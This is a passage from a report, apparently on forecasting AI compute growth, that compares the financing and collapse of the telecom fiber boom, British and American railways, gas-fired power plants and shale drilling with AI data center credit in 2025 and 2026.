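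Power contracts also don't specify which chips a data center will hold. In the example, the 2.4 gigawatts expected in 2029 could support about 1.7 million H100e with the chips in service in early 2026, or about 5.4 million with Vera Rubin. AEP Texas counts cryptocurrency miners as data centers, and a cloud company may use its power to serve ordinary business customers instead of training AI models. To estimate training compute, a forecaster has to match the power contract with a chip order, a chip loan or a lease that names the tenant.

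## The telecom fiber boom and bust

Between 1996 and 2000, American telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable between cities. Then lenders pulled back, many of the companies went bankrupt, and construction fell by about half. People compare AI data centers with this boom more often than with any other. Because the fiber boom and bust are over, a forecaster can check which financial measures changed before construction did, and how many months earlier.

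### Who built the networks, and with whose money

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and set out how local companies could start selling long-distance calls. Home internet use was growing rapidly at the same time. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to this mix of new rules and new technology, and adds that market forecasts were highly uncertain and turned out to be badly wrong.

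*Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper written during the bust, splits phone and network companies ("carriers") by credit rating. Investment-grade carriers such as AT&T raised their capex from $39 billion in 1995 to an annual rate of $90 billion in the second half of 2000. Carriers with junk ratings or no rating raised theirs from under $8 billion to $34 billion, increasing their share of the total from 16% to 28%. The two groups' combined debt grew from $155 billion at the end of 1995 to $380 billion at the end of 2000.

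As a group, the junk-rated carriers used up cash in their operations, so investors paid for the networks and often for the losses too. From 1995 to mid-2000 these carriers raised about $119 billion from bonds, bank loans and share sales, and spent about $84 billion on construction and equipment. In June 2000 they still held $39 billion in cash and short-term investments, which kept construction going for a while after investors stopped paying for it.

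In 1998, RCR Wireless' *`Blueprint and a Prayer' Deals Make Up Much of High-Yield Debt Market* reported a warning about weak junk-bond deals. Communications companies accounted for 22% of the $169 billion of junk bonds sold since the start of 1997. The warning was right about quality, since S&P found that 76% of the bonds that defaulted in 2001 were issued from 1997 to 1999, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). This fits Greenwood and Hanson's finding that borrower quality falls during credit booms.

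### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Carriers justified the fiber construction with a demand forecast. An April 1998 white paper from the US Commerce Department repeated an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The estimate came from UUNET, one of the largest internet backbone companies and by then part of WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure through a white paper by the software company Inktomi to a UUNET executive, Mike O'Dell.

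The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both at AT&T Labs, had checked the claim against what data they could find and published their first results in early 1998. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) updated their estimates. Traffic on US backbones rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, so it did double about every 112 days in that period. By December 2000 it was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month, so after 1996 it had only about doubled each year.

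If traffic had kept doubling every 100 days after the end of 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month four years later, more than a thousand times the actual figure. Coffman and Odlyzko gave a similar check that anyone could have done at the time. If traffic had grown at the claimed pace since 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, at the end of 2000, when few homes had a connection that fast.

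Over two years, traffic would grow about 157-fold at the claimed rate and fourfold at the measured rate. A carrier that built for two years of growth at the claimed rate would end up with nearly 40 times the capacity it needed.

High usage figures could also mislead people who didn't check how they were measured. In May 1998 JANET, the network that connects British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its press release said that afternoon usage had quickly passed 80 of the 90 megabits a second available, which seemed to show that new capacity would fill at once. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily totals that traffic had risen by less than a third and that average weekday use of the link had fallen from about 58% to about 34%.

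Revenue was much smaller than one would expect from the traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko put total US internet revenue below $25 billion in 2000, out of about $300 billion for the telephone industry. The junk-rated carriers alone were spending more than $25 billion on capex.

It is less clear how much of the building was wasteful. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2011) found excessive entry in the routes carriers swapped with or leased from each other, but not in the physical building of networks. A carrier could advertise a national network while owning only part of it, so adding up the maps counted many routes several times. Connection queues in Texas have a similar problem, since several requests can stand for one data center.

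### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Equipment makers lent new carriers the money to buy their equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. That was about a fifth of its 1999 revenue. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Nortel had $4.1 billion in vendor financing commitments at the end of 2000 and that Cisco had $2 billion in vendor financing available in 2001.

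Several of the customers failed soon afterward. Cisco had lent $180 million to ICG Communications, which went bankrupt. Nortel had lent $150 million to NETtel, whose assets drew a top bid of $21.4 million in December 2000. In April 2001 the wireless carrier Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*).

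The headline commitments overstated what suppliers could lose on the loans. Antoniewicz estimated from Lucent's accounts that its customers had drawn about $2 billion of at most $5.5 billion in commitments at the end of its 2000 fiscal year, and that Lucent wrote off about $700 million over nine months. Lost orders hurt Lucent more. The Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing* reported that the company lost about 77% of its stock market value in 2000, planned to cut 10,000 jobs, and by February 2001 needed $6.5 billion of new financing, partly to avoid a junk rating.

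Supplier loans also made equipment orders a less reliable indicator of demand. When a carrier buys equipment with money borrowed from the supplier, the order shows that the supplier is willing to lend, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will use the network. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included a $125 million software sale to Winstar. A compute forecaster who relies mainly on chip orders should therefore subtract, or at least mark, those that a chip supplier has financed or guaranteed.

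### Which signals moved first

The table shows the financial measures alongside carriers' capex. Money raised is the net amount that junk-rated carriers got from bonds, loans and shares. Half-year figures are annualized.

| | Bond spreads | Money raised by junk-rated carriers | Ratings and defaults | Share prices | Capex of all carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | All junk bonds widen after Russia defaults in August | $28 billion | $0.4 billion of telecom junk bonds default | Rising | $74 billion |
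| 1999 | Junk telecom at 513 bp in November | $35 billion | $2.0 billion default | Rising fast | $86 billion |
| First half of 2000 | All junk bonds at about 580 bp by summer | $45 billion | Few warnings | Technology shares peak in March | $107 billion |
| Second half of 2000 | Junk telecom at 1,200 bp in November | $2 billion | Deutsche Telekom downgraded in July; $5.8 billion default in the full year | Junk-rated carriers end the year down 50% | $124 billion |
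| 2001 | Safer telecom bonds narrow, junk telecom returns to record highs by April | Little | Winstar and XO Communications default | Falling, apart from an April rally | Starts to fall |
| 2002 | WorldCom's bonds at 45 cents on the dollar in May | Little | WorldCom cut to junk in May, defaults in July | Reach their low in October | Falls toward half its peak |

Capex was still rising when Antoniewicz's figures end in December 2000, so it could have started falling in about January 2001 at the earliest. Each signal's lead is the number of months from the signal to January 2001. If capex started falling later in 2001, every lead was longer by the same number of months.

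| Signal | Date | Months before January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffman and Odlyzko report that traffic is only doubling yearly | Early 1998 | About 33 to 36 |
| Junk-bond spreads widen after Russia's default | August 1998 | 29 |
| Total junk-bond sales start to fall | 1999 | 12 to 24 |
| Technology shares peak | March 2000 | 10 |
| Deutsche Telekom is downgraded | July 2000 | 6 |
| International telecom bond sales halve | Third quarter of 2000 | 4 to 6 |
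| Junk telecom spreads reach 1,200 bp | November 2000 | 2 |
| WorldCom cut to junk | May 2002 | 16 months after |

The earliest warnings from credit markets were the least useful for timing the bust. The Economist's *Bond blues* (2001) noted that corporate bonds never recovered from the autumn of 1998 and had looked gloomy for two years while share prices soared. Junk-bond sales fell from $139.1 billion in 1998 to $95.1 billion in 1999 and $25.5 billion in the first half of 2000, according to CFO's *Requiem for Junk Bonds* (2000). But investors kept buying telecom bonds after losing interest in nearly everything else. Euromoney's *Best US high yield market issuer Williams Communications* put telecom at nearly 70% of junk-bond deals in 2000. Carriers' capex rose 16% in 1999 and 35% in 2000, so a forecaster who had cut an estimate of fiber construction in the autumn of 1998 would have been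 wrong for more than two years.

Share prices fell before telecom bond sales did. Telecom companies sold a record $46.7 billion of international bonds in the second quarter of 2000, after technology shares had peaked, and $22.9 billion in the third (Cohen and Remolona 2000, *The international debt securities market*). These bonds are only a rough guide to borrowing for American fiber, because European companies sold 85% of them, largely to pay for mobile phone licences. Bidders in Britain and Germany had just promised governments about €89 billion for such licences. Spreads on the safest European carriers' bonds widened in two waves, one right after each auction, from 30–35 basis points over the swap rate (a common interest-rate benchmark) to about 70. They widened mostly because of the added debt, much as spreads on Amazon's bonds did in 2026.

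The best single signal for American fiber construction was probably the amount of money junk-rated carriers could raise. It fell from a yearly rate of $45 billion in the first half of 2000 to $2 billion in the second half, and there was no comparable drop in 1998 or 1999. This gave investors at most six months' warning, and less in practice, because they saw the totals only some time after each quarter ended. Cohen and Remolona's third-quarter figures, for example, appeared in November.

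Capex held up in the second half of 2000 because the carriers drew down about $8 billion of cash, and they still had $31 billion at the end of the year. At that pace the money would have lasted almost two years, but Antoniewicz warned that with larger losses and no new funding it might run out in about two quarters. A forecaster can estimate how long building will hold up after credit tightens by adding a borrower's cash to its committed loans and dividing by its monthly cash burn. For AI developers, the committed loans matter more than the cash because construction lenders promise the money at signing.

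Prices for individual borrowers' debt were a clearer warning than the averages. GlobalCapital's *Telecom Still Under Pressure* reported that loans to Teligent, a wireless carrier, traded at 99 cents on the dollar in December 1999, 60 cents in January 2001 and later about 20 cents. Teligent then filed for bankruptcy in May 2001.

### Bond investors who relaxed too early

Investors became more optimistic just as construction began to decline. *Overview* (Cohen and Remolona, 2001) reports that spreads on A-rated dollar bonds over swap rates fell from 71 basis points to 24 between January and July 2001, and that telecom spreads mostly followed. Telecom bond sales jumped from $19 billion in the last quarter of 2000 to $49 billion in the first quarter of 2001, including a record $16 billion from France Telecom (BIS, 2001). A forecaster watching a broad telecom index would have concluded that the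 worst was over.

Cohen and Remolona noted that many companies used that borrowing to repay older debt instead of buying equipment. Investors still avoided many telecom bonds rated BBB or lower, and Antoniewicz found that spreads on junk telecom bonds had returned to record levels by April. So the average improved because the strongest companies could borrow again, but the carriers that had added the most capacity for their size could not.

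Credit signals failed worst with WorldCom. At one point in 2001, its ten-year bonds yielded 282 basis points more than Treasuries, and some analysts recommended them, according to GlobalCapital's *Sell-Siders Tout Telecom Sector; Buy-Sider Skeptical*. Assuming the usual 40% recovery, that spread implies a default rate of 4.7% a year. WorldCom defaulted in July 2002. Its bonds were already at 45 cents on the dollar when Moody's cut it to junk that May, and they fell only 2 cents further on the news, according to GlobalCapital's *High-Yield Roundup*.

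WorldCom's collapse was a surprise partly because of its accounting fraud. But Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, argue that even with its false earnings, the company looked like a junk borrower long before the rating agencies downgraded it to junk. They think it failed because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. About $30 billion of WorldCom's bonds were among the $158.5 billion of investment-grade bonds that fell to junk in 2002, up from $61 billion in 2001.

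Telecom and other communications companies accounted for 52% of the $97 billion of North American junk bonds that defaulted in 2002. The default rate that year was a record 12.8%. Defaults peaked more than a year after construction started to fall, so they cannot serve as an early warning for compute. They may still help a forecaster estimate how long lenders will stay away. Noam (2006) writes that carriers cut capital investment by half and that the industry stabilized only in 2004.

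### What happened to the cables

The networks kept running when carriers went bankrupt. New owners took over the cable, and creditors took most of the loss. Creditors of the communications companies that defaulted in 2002 recovered about 16 cents on the dollar. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, a carrier that had listed more than $20 billion of assets in its bankruptcy filing.

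When a network sells at a low price, bandwidth prices fall for everyone. An owner who spent $1 billion building a network and wants a 10% return over ten years has to collect about $163 million a year on top of running costs. A buyer who gets the same network for $160 million needs only $26 million a year. Competitors that had paid full price then had to match that buyer's rates or lose customers, so one bankruptcy made others more likely. Companies that used bandwidth, including the internet businesses of the following decade, benefited greatly from the lower prices at the bondholders' expense.

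Most of the cable was dark at first, meaning that no equipment was sending light through it. Estimates from the time put the share of long-distance fiber in use at under 5%. Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic figures show why. At the end of 2000, all US backbone traffic averaged between 60 and 105 gigabits a second. The best equipment of the day could send several hundred gigabits a second through one pair of glass strands, and new cables contained dozens of pairs. Real networks need many routes and spare capacity for busy hours, so they required far more than one pair, but still only a small fraction of the fiber installed.

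The amount of dark fiber overstates the waste, though, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and extra strands add little to it. If 5% of the fiber was in use and traffic doubled each year, carriers would have needed a little over four years to fill the rest. At the growth rate UUNET had claimed, it would have taken about 14 months. Better equipment also kept raising the capacity of each strand, which prolonged the glut.

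The cables are still useful 25 years later. Williams Communications, which Euromoney had named the best junk-bond issuer, defaulted in 2002. Its network passed to Level 3, which became part of the company now called Lumen. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* describes Lumen offering 400-gigabit connections across more than 90,000 route miles to meet demand from AI and cloud companies. Carriers can make this kind of upgrade on older routes by replacing the equipment at the ends, without replacing the fiber.

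### Why chips are different from cable

A data center's building, grid connection and power equipment resemble a fiber route's trench and cable, since they can serve several generations of machines. The chips resemble the electronics at the ends of the route. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a data center's cost and lasts only a few years, whereas most of the cost of a new long-distance fiber route is in the long-lived trench and cable.

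So a credit collapse in AI would leave less behind in the long run than the telecom bust did, but the difference is much smaller over a forecaster's horizon of one to three years. Suppose chips last five years, and a company's purchases, measured in computing power, triple every year until it suddenly stops buying. Most of its computing power is then in new chips, so little of it is due for retirement soon.

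| Years after purchases stop | Compute left if chips last five years | Compute left if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% |
| 2 | 97% | 69% |
| 3 | 89% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

If its chips last five years, a company that stopped adding compute entirely would lose about a tenth of its compute in three years. It would lose much more in missed growth. If frontier training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, holding it flat for two years would leave it at one twenty-fifth of the trend. A forecaster who sees a real credit collapse should therefore expect compute to level off for a while once the projects already funded are finished. Some of those data centers might open without chips, because separate loans often pay for the chips.

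Owners may also switch chips off before they wear out. An old chip is worth running only while its rent covers its electricity and upkeep, and each new generation does more work for the same power. After a bust, buyers who could still pay would find plenty of new chips at low prices, so old ones would go out of use faster. Lit fiber, by contrast, costs very little to keep running, which is one reason the carriers' new owners could cut prices so far and stay in business.

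The largest training run might keep growing through such a bust. A single run uses only part of the world's chips, and a frontier lab with money could rent bankrupt neoclouds' chips for about what it costs to run them. But the labs that now rent the most compute would have to survive, and the bust could happen because those labs failed to pay their rent.

### How far the analogy holds

| | Fiber, 1996 to 2002 | AI data centers, 2025 and 2026 |
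|---|---|---|
| Who borrows | Established carriers and many new ones with junk ratings or none | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, developers, and SPVs that depend on frontier labs |
| Paid from the builders' own cash | Nothing at junk-rated carriers; a large part at investment-grade ones | About 88% at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Use compared with forecasts | Traffic doubled yearly while carriers planned for about twelvefold growth | Chips and finished buildings are scarce; some revenue targets missed |
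| Supplier financing | Loans equal to about a fifth of Lucent's yearly sales | Guarantees from Broadcom, Google and Nvidia |
| Life of the assets | Decades for cable, a few years for its electronics | Decades for buildings and power, roughly three to seven years for chips |

People who liken the AI boom to the telecom boom have good evidence on supplier support and asset lives. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compares Nvidia's support for its customers with the loans from Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, and counts 47 local carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that hyperscalers were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, and compared Nvidia with Cisco in 2000. Dave Friedman, quoted in Quartz, doubts the resale value of chips. On this view the AI boom is riskier than the telecom boom,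 because a lender who seizes five-year-old chips has much less to sell than one who seizes a cable.

The usual reply to comparisons with the telecom bust is that the biggest data center builders are very profitable. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that, unlike the dot-com companies, today's highly valued firms actually have earnings. Anthropic's revenue surge in 2026 also justified its lenders' early confidence. Demand is also easier to see than it was in 1998. Nvidia reports that it could sell more chips than its suppliers can make, and Microsoft has been short of finished buildings, whereas no carrier in 2000 had customers waiting for dark fiber.

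Hyperscalers' profits are less reassuring than they look, because investment-grade telecom carriers were profitable too. WorldCom, one of the carriers that looked safe in 1999, went bankrupt in 2002. The investment-grade carriers' net borrowing equaled 46% of their capex in 1999 and 37% in the second half of 2000. Goldman Sachs expects a similar share for hyperscalers in 2027, with new debt equal to about 41% of capex. This comparison makes the hyperscalers look slightly worse than it should, since the carriers also borrowed to buy back shares and take over rivals, and Goldman's figure may not subtract repayments.

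The best argument against the analogy is therefore about use, and it could weaken quickly. UUNET's claim about traffic growth was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, but people kept repeating it after growth had slowed. AI revenue growth could slow in the same way. OpenAI's stalled revenue in the autumn of 2026 may be an early sign, although two months at one company is thin evidence. Coffman and Odlyzko collected actual internet traffic figures, year by year, and compared them with what builders were assuming. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare the chip-hours that customers pay for with the number that owners have available, but few companies publish these figures. Peak power draw, which ERCOT uses to measure operating sites, is a poor substitute because, like JANET's busy afternoons, it shows use only at the busiest times.

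Oracle, the neoclouds and the developers look most like the carriers that failed. They depend on raising new money, and several rely on a few customers that are losing money. Alphabet and Microsoft could lose all access to the bond market and still pay for a lot of construction from their own cash, which no junk-rated carrier could do in 2000. A credit squeeze on the first group would probably slow total AI construction much less than the telecom squeeze slowed fiber, but it could hit OpenAI hard, because much of its contracted capacity depends on Oracle and SB Energy being able to borrow.

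## Railways, power plants and shale: other debt-funded building booms

The fiber boom is a single case, and WorldCom's fraud may have made it unusual. Railways, gas-fired power plants and shale oil provide more evidence on how long construction continues after investors lose confidence and which projects builders abandon first.

### British railways in the 1840s

According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), British companies roughly tripled the length of the country's railways during the mania of the 1840s, and the industry's total spending was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the modern American economy. Individuals provided nearly all the money, mostly by buying shares. The mania is therefore of little use for understanding bond spreads, but it does show how long construction can continue after a crash.

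| Year | Miles in service | Miles added since the year before | Yearly revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | 296 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 606 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 803 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 1,182 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 869 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 625 | £2,080 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 269 | £2,220 |

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849. But the companies added the most miles in 1848, and about two-thirds of the miles added between 1845 and 1851 came in 1848 or later. Investors usually paid for their shares in instalments when the company called for the money, so people who bought in 1845 were still funding construction years later. A lender who commits a construction loan at signing and releases it in stages is in a similar position.

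Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in about £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. The lines cost 50% to 100% more than that, and most seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Annual revenue on those lines was therefore about 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before the companies paid for coal, staff or repairs.

Railway investors could have foreseen the shortfall, according to Odlyzko's *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), because trustworthy figures available at the time showed that there would be too little traffic to produce the promised revenue. Odlyzko's work with Coffman on internet traffic makes the same point about the late 1990s. In both booms, checking demand gave better warning than watching prices, though it did not show when the building would stop.

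Railways' reported profits gave little warning that returns would fall. For example, a railway that had opened 250 of its planned 300 miles could count the revenue from all 250 but pay dividends only on the capital for 150, because shares in an unfinished branch usually earned nothing until the whole branch opened. Returns therefore looked healthy until the branches were complete. Hyperscalers' profits have a milder version of this problem, because a company that is building fast pays for its chips now but deducts their cost from profit over several years.

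### American railroads and 150 years of corporate bonds

American railroads relied heavily on bonds. In September 1873 Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a financial panic. Using data on American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2008, Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2011) found in *Corporate Bond Default Risk* that 36% of the market, by face value, defaulted between 1873 and 1875. Stanford GSB (2011) reports that the yearly default rate peaked at 17% in the 1870s, compared with 8% during the Great Depression.

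Giesecke and colleagues found that credit spreads did not predict these waves of default, whereas share returns, share price volatility and changes in GDP were strong predictors of the market's default rate. Spreads also did not adjust after defaults. These findings concern the whole market from year to year, so they do not contradict the evidence that the price of insurance against a company's default often rises before that company is downgraded.

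Over the long run, spreads were about twice the losses from default, leaving lenders a premium of about 80 basis points. The rough 15% estimate of Oracle's real chance of default assumed that half of its spread was premium, which is in line with this average.

Credit spreads can predict investment, as Gilchrist and Zakrajšek found, without predicting defaults if most of their useful information is in the excess bond premium, which reflects how willing lenders are to take risk. In that case, a forecaster should treat a market-wide rise in spreads as evidence about the supply of credit and use other evidence to estimate the risk of default.

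Credit spreads also predict the wider economy less well when the data include the years before the Second World War. *Reconstructing a Century of U.S. Corporate Bonds* (Ghaderi, Plante and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of more than 100,000 bonds over 128 years, in which spreads still predict the course of the economy, but less accurately once those earlier years are included. This is a problem for forecasting AI construction, because the older data are more likely to include building booms that companies financed with bonds.

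Railroad defaults disrupted operations more than the telecom bankruptcies. When a railroad defaulted, a court appointed a receiver to run it, but Cotter (2021) notes in *Off the Rails* that receivers after 1873 lacked the legal tools to maintain operations fully. Local banks affected by the defaults lost deposits and lent less. Modern bankruptcy law makes it much easier to keep a company running, so a bankrupt data center owner would more likely keep operating, as Global Crossing did, than suffer the disruption of an 1870s railroad.

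### Gas-fired power plants, 1999 to 2003

Power plant contracts most closely resemble those of AI data centers. Lenders are normally repaid from a long-term agreement to sell the plant's electricity, usually to a utility, much as Lake Mariner's lenders are repaid from rent. But during the boom, many developers built "merchant" plants, which had no long-term buyer and sold their power at market prices. These were more like a neocloud's chips without long-term customer contracts.

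Platt (2003), in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, expected the industry to add about 290 gigawatts in the ten years from 1998. High gas prices, the California power crisis, Enron's collapse, excess capacity in places such as Texas, and the withdrawal of credit all helped end the boom. At Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona, the margin between the price of power and the cost of the gas to make it fell from about $69 per megawatt-hour in 2001 to $11 in 2002. Lenders and builders were reacting to some of the same bad news, so this case cannot show how much of the decline was due to credit alone.

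The main measures peaked in different years.

| Measure | Peak | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Project loans and bonds for US power plants | $42.8 billion in 2001 | $12.6 billion in 2002 |
| Plants announced, in study, in permitting or under construction | 489 GW in November 2001 | Fell to 354 GW |
| Plants under construction | 113 GW in May 2002 | Fell 38% |
| Plants completed | 54 GW in 2002, a record at the time | |

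The lending figures come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Investment in power generation* (2003), a presentation by Guillaume de Luze of the bank Société Générale. The pipeline and construction figures come from EC&M's *Competition Drives Down the Cost of Electricity*, and the completion figures from Modern Power Systems' *Plant construction hits record levels*.

In 2002, lending fell by 70% while builders completed a record amount of power plant capacity. The industry had expected more, and only about three-quarters of that amount was finished, so roughly 18 gigawatts did not open on time. Developers put on hold or canceled over 175 gigawatts that year, nearly ten times the shortfall, but most of those projects were not due to open until later.

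In January 2002 Calpine, one of the largest builders, announced that it would finish all 27 plants it was already building and put on standby another 34 that it had not started building, according to ENR's *Calpine Pulls the Plug on Plants*. It had aimed to have 70 gigawatts in operation by 2005. It now expected to have 26.3 gigawatts by mid-2003 and held another 15.1 in reserve. Nearly 29 gigawatts of the original goal were neither expected by mid-2003 nor in reserve.

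Some builders did stop partway. AES halted work on Mountainview, an $800 million plant in California, in the spring of 2002 after spending more than $100 million on it, the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plants Put on Hold* (2002) reported. That August, Mirant suspended a plant in Washington State that was about 34% complete, according to GlobeSt's *Enron Sells Power Plant Development Rights at Port of Longview* (2002). Mirant, which had a junk rating, was also delaying a California plant as part of a $2 billion cut in its capital spending.

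A simple rule explains why the early projects stopped and the late ones went ahead. If a builder has already spent a fraction f of the total cost C, it should finish the plant when the completed plant will be worth more than the money still to spend:

V > (1 − f) × C

If the fall in power prices had cut the value of a finished plant to 60% of its cost, AES would have had to spend another $700 million at Mountainview for a plant worth $480 million. Mirant would have had to spend 66% of the full cost to get back 60%. A half-built plant would have been worth finishing. Lenders face the same choice when a borrower fails, because a half-built plant is poor collateral. De Luze reported that lenders were still paying to complete plants where that made sense, and were taking ownership of them.

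By the same rule, data centers look easier to abandon than gas plants. At Epoch AI's prices, an owner with a finished building and no chips has spent about 32% of the total cost, roughly the same share as Mirant had when it stopped. Buying the chips would make sense only if the running site were worth more than about 68% of its full cost. A finished roof in a satellite image is therefore weaker evidence of future compute when credit is tight than when it is easy. But chips would probably get cheaper in a bust, which would lower that threshold, and some owners would have chip orders they could not cancel.

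A long-term contract protected lenders only while the buyer stayed in business. When the British power company TXU Europe failed in 2002, several plants that had relied on its purchase agreements had to sell at market prices, which had dropped 30% since 1999. Data centers that depend on rent from OpenAI have the same weakness, unless another company has guaranteed the rent.

Refinancing was another delayed problem, because many plants had "mini-perm" loans, which cover construction and the first few years of operation and then fall due all at once. S&P estimated that about $90 billion of the industry's debt would come due by the end of 2006, and de Luze expected many of the refinancings to turn into restructurings. *The "End Game" For Merchant Power*, published by projectfinance.law, predicted that owners would hand plants to their lenders, who would eventually sell them at a discount to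 buyers seeking a 15% return.

Builders then had little reason to start new plants for years. Graham and Eubanks (2003), in *Deregulating into Permanent Boom and Bust*, used industry forecasts in which plants already committed kept capacity growing faster than demand through 2006. Spare capacity would not fall back to its 2001 level until after 2012, or until 2007 at the earliest if construction stopped after 2004 and demand grew unusually fast.

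An AI glut could end much sooner, because demand for compute has been growing much faster than demand for electricity. Customers need about nine years to absorb 20% excess capacity if demand grows 2% a year, but about five months if it grows 50% a year. But this depends on demand continuing to grow, and a collapse in AI lending would probably happen because lenders had begun to doubt that it would.

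### Are chips more like wells or like track?

Shale drillers reacted much faster than railways or power companies. Many had junk ratings and had borrowed heavily to drill before 2014. They can drill a well and bring it into production within a few months. A well's output often falls by more than half in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to keep production steady.

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $50 in January 2015. The number of active American oil rigs, as counted by the oilfield services company Baker Hughes, fell from about 1,600 in October 2014 to about 800 in early April 2015 and a little over 300 by May 2016. Production continued to rise until the spring of 2015, then fell by roughly a tenth over the next year and a half. Cheaper oil would have cut drilling even if lenders had kept lending freely, so shale is better evidence of how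 quickly borrowers can stop drilling than of how much credit matters.

Compute falls more slowly when a company stops buying chips than oil production does when a company stops drilling, because a well's output declines with age and a chip's does not. Suppose a well produces 100 units of oil in its first year, then 35, 22, 16 and 12 before it closes. A company that had drilled the same number of wells every year would see its production fall to 46% of the old level within a year of stopping. A company that had bought the same number of chips every year, each lasting five years, would still have 80% of its compute a year after it stopped buying. If its purchases had been tripling every year, as in the fiber comparison, it would have 99%.

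A chip's income falls over time, as a shale well's output does, because better chips reduce the rent that older ones can earn. A lender should therefore judge a chip loan roughly as it would a loan to a shale driller, and insist on quick repayment. But a forecaster looking only one to three years ahead can treat installed chips as nearly permanent, like railway track.

| | Time to build | Useful life | When money became scarce |
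|---|---|---|---|
| British railway lines | Several years | Decades | Companies added the most miles three years after shares peaked |
| Gas-fired plants | One to three years, after one to three years of siting, permits and financing | 20 years or more | Builders completed a record amount that year, and construction then fell |
| Shale wells | A few months | Most output comes early | Drillers halved the number of rigs in about six months |
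| AI buildings and power connections | Often two years or more | Decades | No comparable case yet |
| AI chips | Months to a year or more, depending on supply | Roughly three to seven years | No comparable case yet |

New chip purchases could still fall as quickly as drilling did. A neocloud that arranges a separate loan for each order would probably have to cut first, within a few quarters of losing its lenders. Anthropic's lenders have already committed the money for its racks, so its deliveries should continue for longer. Total compute would keep rising, but more slowly, so a forecast that assumes training compute grows fivefold a year would be too high.

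### The size of the boom and the selection problem

By mid-2025, spending on data centers and chip factories equaled about 1% of US GDP. In a comparison by Aldasoro and colleagues, that was about as large as the shale boom and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom, which ended in 2012, were each more than five times as large relative to their economies.

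The AI boom has grown since then. Data centers alone accounted for about 0.5% of GDP at the time, and analysts' forecasts implied 0.8% to 1.3% within five years. If US data center spending has since grown as fast as capex at the four largest hyperscalers, which rose 84% in a year, it has already reached about 0.9% of GDP.

Economic growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after an investment boom ended than during the boom. The largest drop followed the American technology boom, although it was one of the smaller booms relative to GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues also found little evidence that booms raised growth over the following five years. An economy-wide slowdown after the AI boom would reduce the advertising and cloud income that hyperscalers use to pay for most of their construction, so it could weaken even companies that do not depend on lenders.

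Railway and power plant builders finished most of the projects they had started, and the projects they canceled were mainly ones they had not. If AI followed the power plant pattern and credit became unavailable at the end of 2026, a forecaster might cut the capacity expected to open in 2027 by about a quarter and the capacity expected in 2029 by much more. The one-quarter figure comes from one industry in one year, so it is only a starting point.

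These cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember booms that ended badly. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, which was also huge and speculative. Richard Cort published several pamphlets claiming that the railways were financial failures and were paying dividends out of investors' capital, but the lines succeeded and investors judged the boom worthwhile. Cort was silent during the mania of the 1840s, then announced in 1849 that events had proved his warnings right.

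The bias can be large. Suppose 8 of 20 big building booms ended in a bust, and historians wrote about all 8 busts but only 3 of the 12 booms that ended quietly. A reader of these histories would count 8 busts in 11 booms, or 73%, when the true share was 40%. The comparison by Aldasoro and colleagues has a similar limit, since every past boom in it has an end date.

Warning signals have the same problem. After a bust, it is easy to find some price that moved early enough to warn of it. Judging whether that price is a reliable signal would require knowing how often it also moved during booms that ended without a bust, and few people collect those cases. The long bond records are better evidence because they include quiet years as well as crises, and in them credit spreads did not predict defaults.

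## The AI credit squeeze of 2025 and 2026 compared with what was built

Railways, fiber networks and power plants all kept growing for a while after investors lost confidence. The AI buildout has now had its own credit squeeze, which forecasters can compare with evidence of construction from satellites and permits. From September 2025 investors charged AI companies more but kept lending, and in September 2026 some stopped lending for a while. Most reports of late data centers came between those dates, when AI companies were borrowing more than ever.

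### Measuring construction without relying on borrowers

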